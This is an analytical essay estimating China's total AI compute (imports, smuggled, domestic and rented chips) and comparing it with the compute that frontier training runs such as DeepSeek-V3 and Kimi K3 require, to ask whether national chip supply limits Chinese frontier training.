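# Whether compute limits bind frontier AI training in China

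## The question and the quantities behind it

Companies train modern AI models by doing arithmetic on enormous quantities of text and other data, using specialised chips mostly from the American firm Nvidia. AI compute is the capacity of these chips to do that arithmetic. Chinese organisations can use roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which chips they may buy. Analysts disagree about whether this small national total is what holds back frontier training in China, meaning the training of models at or near the highest capability or scale of the day.

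China's labs complain of a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", by which he meant computing power. Zhang reported the remark in July 2026, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, from meeting minutes that DeepSeek had not confirmed.

One large training run would occupy only a few per cent of the chips China can use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts chips bought, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad, and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the leading American runs of its time at about 100,000 chips. If those are H100s, such a run would take 2 to 6 per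 cent of China's total. A companion ChinaTalk article of the same title works back from demand and estimates that training at all Chinese labs together needs a pool of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, still under 5 per cent of 2.8 million.

Some argue that China's total chip supply is still the limit, because fewer chips in the country mean fewer for each lab, and so smaller training runs and fewer experiments before them. The Hudson Institute and Anthropic both argue along these lines. Anthropic is an American lab that competes with the Chinese ones and has an interest in the answer.

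CSIS takes the opposite position: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." On this view, China would need only one lab with enough good chips in one place, no matter how far the country as a whole lagged behind.

### What it means for a limit to bind

A limit is a binding constraint if loosening it slightly would change the result. For example, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the supply of high-bandwidth memory currently binds the output of Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. More memory would mean more finished chips, while more of some other part would mostly go unused. The binding constraint can change over time. Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to move to the chips' weaker performance as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030.

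A compute limit can bind every lab in a country without binding the country as a whole. Suppose a country has 1,000 chips. Ten labs hold 50 each, and the other 500 run chatbots and shopping recommendations. A frontier run needs 100 chips for three months, so no lab can do it, though the country has ten times the chips required. If the country got 20 more chips, divided as before, each lab would get one and still be unable to start. But if one lab borrowed 50 chips from another for three months, it could do the run without any new chips. If the run needed 1,500 chips, borrowing would not be enough, and the national total would be the binding limit.

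The example favors the concentration view in one respect, because it assumes that labs can easily borrow chips from each other. Real labs are rivals, and if they won't lend to each other and no government makes them, increasing the country's total stock may be an easier way to give one lab enough chips. In the example, doubling the stock to 2,000 and dividing it the same way would also work. How much the total matters therefore depends partly on how hard it is to move chips between labs.

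Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to scarce capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A start-up limited by capital rather than chip supply would gain little from looser export controls.

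### From the national total to one run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs. One such operation is a FLOP. To get from a country's chips to the FLOP of a single run, one multiplies:

national total × share available to one lab × share usable in one training cluster × peak speed per chip × model FLOP utilisation × run time

A training cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to train one model together. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful model arithmetic during training; chips lose the rest waiting for data and for each other. In the table's example, the total is ChinaTalk's estimate and the peak speed is that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, rounded up slightly. The other values are invented.

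| Step | Value | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National total, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million |
| Share available to one lab | 10% | 280,000 |
| Share usable in one cluster | 30% | 84,000 |
| Peak speed per H100 | 10^15 FLOP per second | 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
| MFU | 35% | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Run time | 100 days | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

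Actual shares can be much smaller. According to Zhang's report of the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them only two months old. That is 0.7 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. For clusters, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is among the largest AI data centres in China and has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

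Because the factors multiply, 10 per cent more of any one of them gives 10 per cent more FLOP. So which factor binds depends on how far labs and governments can change each one, and at what price. The factors are also not independent. A million weak, poorly connected chips would raise the national total but lower the share that one cluster can use.

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, applied the same reasoning to Huawei's Ascend chips. In theory, all the Ascends could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, forty times as much as the run in the table. They still thought the chips were probably insufficient for a leading model, because dozens of developers share them, inference uses many of them, and large Ascend clusters have had poor MFU. They didn't quantify these losses, so their conclusion is a judgement.

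### Training, inference and research

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the trained model to answer users or generate data. Inference needs chips continuously because users send questions at all hours, while training happens in episodes. ChinaTalk assumes in its demand estimate that training clusters train for about four months of the year and otherwise stand idle or switch to inference.

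A lab that says it lacks compute may mean compute for training or for inference. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes outages, rationing and price rises at the Chinese model companies MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. This is a shortage of compute for inference. On its own, it is weak evidence about training, though training and inference compete for some of the same chips.

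The compute for the final training run, which produces the released model, also differs from research compute, which is everything a lab uses to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and the final run itself. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that delivering current projects used up most Chinese compute while OpenAI had chips to spare for exploring new designs. He was describing a shortage of research compute, which a country could have even with ample chips for any one final run.

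The compute used in the final run depends largely on the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). In many current models, these are only part of the total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token. According to the DeepSeek minutes, today's largest models have roughly 800 billion active parameters and the most advanced Chinese ones tens of billions. American labs do not generally publish such figures, so the 800 billion is Liang's belief about his competitors. If he is right, the run in the table would be enough to train a model of that size on some 50 trillion tokens.

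Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train at that scale even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing power. But a final run would cost much less than that. The run in the table takes about 200 million chip-hours, or $600 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Presumably he meant the cost of buying the hardware, or of all the research that such a model would require.

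### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI, uses the speed at 8-bit precision. On this measure, Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77.

H100e understates how useful Nvidia's H20 is for inference, which is running models for users, but it is a fairer guide to the chip's usefulness for training. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They count as only 224,000 H100e in the national total because each has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed. But inference speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip's memory can supply data to its arithmetic units. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, and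 ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference.

Even for training, it is a rough guide. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that an 8-bit comparison misses the newest chips' ability to calculate at 4-bit precision, which is twice as fast. The links between chips matter more, because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, and these links are far slower than a chip's own memory. Eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second but a network bandwidth of only 14.4. A cluster of many weak chips has to use the network more often than a cluster of a few strong ones, and past some size extra chips add nothing.

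ChinaTalk illustrates this with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best in a handful of well-connected data centres. The second has about 7 million chips, including perhaps 50,000 of the best, which are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country can train the next generation of frontier models. The first does seem better placed to do so, but the article doesn't model a training run to support its conclusion, and the example is extreme.

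Software creates another gap between peak speed and useful work. Engineers have refined CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it unstable and badly documented. They also cite tests in which DeepSeek got about 60 per cent of an H100's performance from an Ascend 910C, somewhat below the 77 per cent that the unit implies. ChinaTalk's article on unequal chips rates the 910C much lower, slightly below the H20 for training, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

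### Why China has a mixture of chips

US export controls explain much of the variety. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chips above certain levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but less network bandwidth. A revision in October 2023 restricted those chips too and set much stricter limits on speed, so Nvidia designed the H20. Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025, when the department began to require a licence. In July 2025 the company announced that licences would be granted. Smugglers meanwhile brought in better chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025. Huawei built up its Ascend line, partly with chip dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND's *China's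 AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC produced some 3 million of these dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, though a US rule of November 2026 narrowed that route.

Domestic chips make up more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia's still dominate frontier training (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, July 2026).

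### Three outcomes that compute might limit

People disagree partly because they are asking about different results. The most modest result is completing one frontier-scale training run. CSIS thinks China has enough chips to match American runs of about 100,000 chips and could possibly keep pace for some time beyond that. It also thinks a single model may need millions of chips by 2030, and then the national total would matter even on the concentration view.

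Matching the best models is a harder test. A lab might match the largest American training run and still get a weaker model because it could run fewer experiments beforehand. It might also do well with a smaller run and better methods. RAND expected China to match American model capabilities during 2025. In November 2026, Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, still put the American lead at six to nine months, and according to the DeepSeek minutes, that company was 12 to 18 months behind. Such a lag could reflect a shortage of compute but does not prove one, since American labs also have more revenue and attract many of China's researchers.

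The national total matters most directly for sustaining several leading labs at once. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Similarly, a small total limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train simultaneously and how widely they can deploy them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e for all the chips inside China, not including those rented abroad.

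## How much AI compute China can use

Nobody has a complete list of the AI chips that Chinese organisations own or rent. ChinaTalk reached its total of 2.8 million H100e by estimating four parts separately and adding them up. The figure for legal imports is fairly reliable, but the figure for chips rented abroad, the largest of the four, is mostly informed guesswork.

| Part | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of total |
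| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The count runs to roughly the end of 2025. It leaves out orders that were still waiting for approval, and it doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

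### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Nvidia sold about 1.9 million AI chips to Chinese customers between 2020 and April 2025. More than three-quarters were H20s, but these make up only about half of the legally imported compute because each one is slow at arithmetic. ChinaTalk took the numbers from Epoch AI, whose estimates draw on companies' accounts and analysts' reports. The estimates are most reliable for the models that Nvidia designed for China, since almost all of those went to Chinese buyers. China's share of A100s is harder to estimate because Nvidia sold them worldwide. Even a large error in that share would hardly affect the total, because China's A100s come to about 62,000 H100 equivalents.

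In December 2025 the US government began to allow sales of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Large deliveries would have made ChinaTalk's count out of date, but Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equal to about 700,000 H100e. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip company T-Head, delivered almost as many chips as Huawei, but those chips equal only about 200,000 H100e. Some of these counts stop in mid-2025, so they are a little low.

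The bigger doubt is whether Chinese chips run as fast as their manufacturers state, as the unit assumes. ChinaTalk considers this an open question. By stated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that ranking covered only official sales. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips, nearly all of which are Nvidia's, brings Nvidia's total to almost 900,000 H100e and keeps it ahead.

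### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimated rented compute by starting from known projects. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba all use data centres in Southeast Asia, and other sites in Asia, Europe and the United States also rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk used tender documents and press reports to give each project or region a plausible range, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from every range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median total was 1,026,000 H100e.

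The compute that Chinese companies rent from cloud providers is the weakest part of the count. The biggest variable in the simulation is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million, but no median. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips that their owners don't rent out and chips that the leading American labs use. King expects the true figure to be close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate. It is probably somewhat higher, since some rentals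 must go unreported, but this evidence doesn't rule out a figure above ChinaTalk's upper limit of 1.8 million.

A single data centre can noticeably change how much AI compute China can use. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes one, also in Johor, that grew from 282,000 H100e in January 2026 to 584,000 in October. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips. If Chinese companies rented all the new capacity, the site would have raised ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute by almost 30 per cent within nine months. The US rule of November 2026, which requires licences for many such rentals, could bring the figure back down.

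### Smuggled chips

For 2024, ChinaTalk used a model of chip smuggling by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e, which slightly overstates their computing power because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were slower A100s. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e.

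For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000 shortly before publication, but ChinaTalk raised its assumptions, which increased the median by 30 per cent, after news broke of a criminal case over an alleged scheme to divert some $2.6 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro.

Epoch AI made a more detailed estimate using two calculations. The first estimates how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent.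 This gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation starts from the grey market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, each selling between a few hundred and many thousands of chips a year. Multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, and adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, gave about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the two results into a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

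The two approaches should agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer. They roughly do, which is somewhat reassuring, but both use some of the same cases, and the crucial detection rate is a guess informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Almost 90 per cent of the compute in the documented cases comes from two companies, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed.

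The Megaspeed case has become less certain. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its chips, which Epoch AI counts as 111,000 H100e. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald also cites press reports that a single network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would exceed all the cases in Epoch AI's list, though some of the same chips may appear in both.

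Trade statistics suggest that smuggling is extensive. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100e. This figure is a check on the smuggling estimate and shouldn't be added to the 660,000.

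Nanos, Patel and Sherman, who work with the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Their public evidence is that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as Taiwan-to-China trade only in China's statistics. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

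The older buildings at the DayOne site hold about 700 H100e per megawatt, and the site as a whole, with its newer chips, holds about 1,200. At those densities, 1.5 gigawatts would hold between 1 and 1.9 million H100e. This estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, but it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, and the detailed data behind it are private. ChinaTalk's 452,000 looks low given the newer evidence. Replacing it with Epoch AI's 660,000 would raise the national total to about 3.05 million.

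### How wide the supply range should be

Adding up the lower ends of the four parts, and then the upper ends, gives almost exactly ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total would reach either extreme only if all four parts were very low or very high at once. If their errors were independent, the 90 per cent range would be only about 2.2 to 4 million.

The wider range is still worth keeping. The errors are partly linked, since tighter control of smuggling, for example, would lead companies to rent more. The range for each part also depends on its author's assumptions, which can change quickly, as the Supermicro news showed.

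### Working backwards from demand

The second ChinaTalk estimate ignores chip sales and asks how much compute China's AI services and labs would need. ChinaTalk calculates this in a few steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference running at any moment | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips needed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
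| Minimum installed | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

Business use of AI models is the largest item in the inference figure, at about 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each use more than 10 billion. At 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour, processing those tokens would take 41,000 H100e running all year. ChinaTalk added rough guesses for other American providers, then assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 per cent as much as American ones. It considers any figure between 20,000 and 70,000 H100e plausible.

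Other estimates are even less certain. ChinaTalk allocates 30,000 H100e to recommendation systems for shopping and video apps, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses combined, the figure in which it has least confidence. By contrast, about 300 million occasional chatbot users need only 1,000 H100e in total.

Inference chips are idle some of the time, because companies keep spare capacity for peaks and demand falls at night. ChinaTalk assumes that 55 per cent are in use at any given moment, and so divides 237,000 by 0.55.

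The training figure starts from DeepSeek's V3 model, which DeepSeek reported took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train. ChinaTalk increased that by half because it suspects Chinese labs of understating their compute. It then scaled the result up to five large labs, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military organisations, and added video, image and self-driving models, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year and runs for 80 per cent of that time provides 2,336 hours, so the work requires about 128,000 H100e.

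Up to this point, the calculation gives only 558,000 H100e, a fifth of the supply estimate. ChinaTalk then divides this figure by fleet utilisation, the share of all purchased chips working at a given moment, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet switched on. Based on conversations and figures that others have proposed, it takes 20 per cent as its central value and considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible. The total matches the supply estimate at 20 per cent, but would be 5.6 million H100e at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

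The authors of the two ChinaTalk estimates did not compare numbers until both had finished, so nobody adjusted one to fit the other. But the agreement is still weak confirmation. Almost any supply estimate within ChinaTalk's own range would have matched some plausible value for fleet utilisation. Near 20 per cent, a change of a single percentage point moves the total by about 140,000 H100e. (ChinaTalk gives 186,000, which is the average over the whole range from 10 to 30 per cent.)

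The last step also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 H100e already include inference chips waiting for users and training chips waiting for the next run. If only 20 per cent of chips are working at a given moment, the total should be the number working divided by 20 per cent. The number working is about 271,000 H100e, made up of 237,000 for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training, so the total would be only 1.4 million. ChinaTalk's arithmetic would hold if 20 per cent were the share of chips in service at all, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of China's chips are out of service when Chinese AI companies are rationing their users.

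ChinaTalk's projections for the end of 2026 are another sign that the method is fragile. If inference grows fivefold, roughly the recent global growth rate for tokens, the same formula gives 11 million H100e. Chinese companies could hardly obtain that many chips in a year. They would more likely use idle chips first, which would raise fleet utilisation.

The demand estimate helps rule out extremes. China could hardly run its present services and labs on 200,000 H100e, and it would probably struggle to use 20 million.

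### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production, and finds that since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e, divided by a world total of about 20 million, gives China a higher share, 14 per cent.

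Rented chips explain most of the difference. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total. That is closer to Epoch AI's figure than ChinaTalk's own two estimates are to each other, but the two organisations use much of the same data on legal imports and Huawei's production.

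Another Epoch AI dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, sorts chips by owner, so compute that a Chinese lab rents from an American cloud company counts as American. Until April 2026, the dataset also left out smuggled chips. For both reasons, its older figures understate how much compute China can use.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington lets Chinese firms keep renting through large American cloud companies, Rhodium Group expects the American advantage to peak at 7 to 1 in 2027. ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's figure for the American share give a corresponding ratio of about 5 to 1 at the end of 2025, which is compatible with Rhodium Group's estimate if the gap has been widening.

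### The official Chinese figures

The Chinese government publishes statistics on what it calls intelligent computing capacity, measured in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision by June 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) quotes nearly the same number, 780, from the head of the National Data Administration.

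Later figures are much higher. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites the administration's annual report, which gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that a vice minister of industry gave a figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026.

An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so one EFLOPS equals roughly 1,000 H100e. The official figures convert to about 0.8 million H100e in mid-2025, 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 1.9 million in March 2026.

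The figure for the end of 2025 is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the growth it implies is questionable. China would have had to install 800,000 H100e in six months. That is nearly as much as all Chinese chipmakers had delivered up to that point, and Nvidia's official sales to China had largely stopped. Tao reports that the market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025.

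The government may have begun to count more data centres, or companies may have switched on chips they had bought earlier. The later figure may also have been measured at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision. Most AI chips are twice as fast at 8-bit, and doubling 788 gives 1,576, very close to the later figure. In that case, the end-2025 total would be worth only 0.8 million H100e. But capacity would then have barely grown in half a year, so a change of precision is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

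It is also unclear how officials calculate the total. At the end of 2025 the state's monitoring system covered 857 EFLOPS and could direct work to only 96 of them, according to a Xinhua news report, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). About 700 EFLOPS of the total therefore lay outside the system, and officials presumably relied on surveys or estimates to count them. Data centre operators have little reason to declare smuggled chips, but they may well declare old or slow ones that ChinaTalk ignores. The official statistics are consistent with a stock of between 0.8 and 1.9 million H100e inside China, but they are not precise enough to show which of the other estimates is right.

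### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | H100e | Date | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | About end of 2025 | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk, supply without rentals | 1.8 million (1.1 to 3.0 million) | About end of 2025 | Chips inside China only |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million (1.9 to 5.6 million) | Early 2026 | Chips needed for estimated workloads; no separate figure for rentals |
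| Epoch AI, national share | About 10% of the world total | Since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones; no rentals |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips only |
| King | 670,000 to 9 million | About end of 2025 | Rented chips only |
| Tao, official figure | 0.8 million | June 2025 | Declared capacity, presumably inside China |
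| CCPIT, official figure | 1.6 million if at 16-bit | End of 2025 | Same, perhaps with a wider count |
| Xinhua Daily Telegraph, official figure | 1.9 million if at 16-bit | March 2026 | Same, but from a different ministry |

The most useful range for comparison with training runs is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, with a central value of 2.8 million. This range includes chips rented abroad, and without them the central value is 1.8 million.

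These figures describe the start of 2026, and China has certainly added chips since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. China's stock has probably grown more slowly than the world's, because few H200s have arrived and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure for December 2026 is more likely to be in the upper half of the range than the lower, unless the new rental rule has already cut off a large part of the chips abroad.

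## How much of the national total one frontier training run takes

The final training run of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, probably took about a thousandth of the computation China's chips could do in a year. A run on the scale that DeepSeek's founder attributes to the largest American models would use 4 to 5 per cent of the chips for two or three months. Both estimates assume that China's total, including chips rented abroad, is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, and exclude the experiments that come before a final run.

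### From parameters to chip-hours

To get from a model to the hardware needed to train it, one starts from the six-FLOP rule of thumb and converts the result to chip-hours:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600)

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. The training software first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or two FLOP. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four FLOP. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

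Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks. Each token passes through only a few of these, so the compute needed for training depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the first formula but treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The estimates leave out attention (the part of the model that relates each token to the others) and the work of routing tokens to experts. They also exclude post-training, the later stage in which developers tune the model using examples and trial and error.

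### DeepSeek-V3 as a check

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test of the formulas because DeepSeek disclosed the model's size and its training hours. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s for 55 days. The first formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running that many chips for 55 days takes 2.7 million chip-hours, close to the 2.788 million that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives for the full training.

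An H800 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these figures imply an MFU of 33 per cent, measured against the chip's peak at 16-bit precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training, and the chips are twice as fast at 8-bit. Against the 8-bit peak, the MFU was only about 17 per cent. The calculations below use the 16-bit peak and an MFU of 30 per cent, which Cunningham also assumes for large runs on Huawei's chips.

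If DeepSeek used 50 per cent more hours than it disclosed, as ChinaTalk assumes, the implied MFU would fall to 22 per cent. That is possible, but the disclosed figures are consistent with each other without any extra hours.

If 2.8 million H100e ran all year, they would provide 24.5 billion chip-hours. V3's training would take about 0.01 per cent of that. The run was small even for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar quality with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, took eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million).

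### Kimi K3

Chinese runs have grown since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is even larger. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained the model on, and Nvidia's page for the model lists the amount as undisclosed. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount that the delivery company Meituan disclosed for its LongCat model, and estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^25, and Cunningham doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter here. Assuming 35 trillion tokens is reasonable, given that DeepSeek used 33 trillion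 for V4-Pro, but Moonshot could have used half or twice as many.

At 30 per cent MFU, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 22 million H100e-hours. That is 0.09 per cent of the 24.5 billion chip-hours that China's stock could provide in a year. Spread over 90 days, the run would occupy about 10,000 H100e, or 0.4 per cent of the stock. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, both shares would double but stay under 1 per cent.

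The reported details of Moonshot's hardware roughly fit this estimate. Rooprai of Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that Moonshot has access to about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba, one of its investors. The Next Web, summarising the same report, says Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster. If the chips are as fast as H100s, they could have completed the final run in about 47 days.

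The chips may be slower than that. Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s, which Alibaba denies, and the Hopper generation also includes the much slower H20. The same run would take about ten months on 20,000 H20s, so Moonshot would almost certainly have needed other chips as well. It apparently had some, since three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including the most advanced Blackwell generation.

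K3 is close to the frontier in capability but not in training compute. Its estimated compute is about a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, the figure Cunningham compares it with. A 2023 US executive order made that figure the threshold for reporting training runs, and many people have since used it as shorthand for frontier training. K3 also probably took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 did in 2024, if GPU-hours are a fair guide. So a strong model can be trained with a tiny part of China's compute, but K3 doesn't show how much a Chinese lab would need to match the largest American runs.

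Even so, Moonshot is short of chips. The Information reports that the company was already planning a significantly larger successor, Kimi K4, and needed more Blackwells to train it. A run ten times the size of K3's would still take less than 1 per cent of China's yearly chip-hours, so Moonshot's difficulty is getting hold of chips that are good enough.

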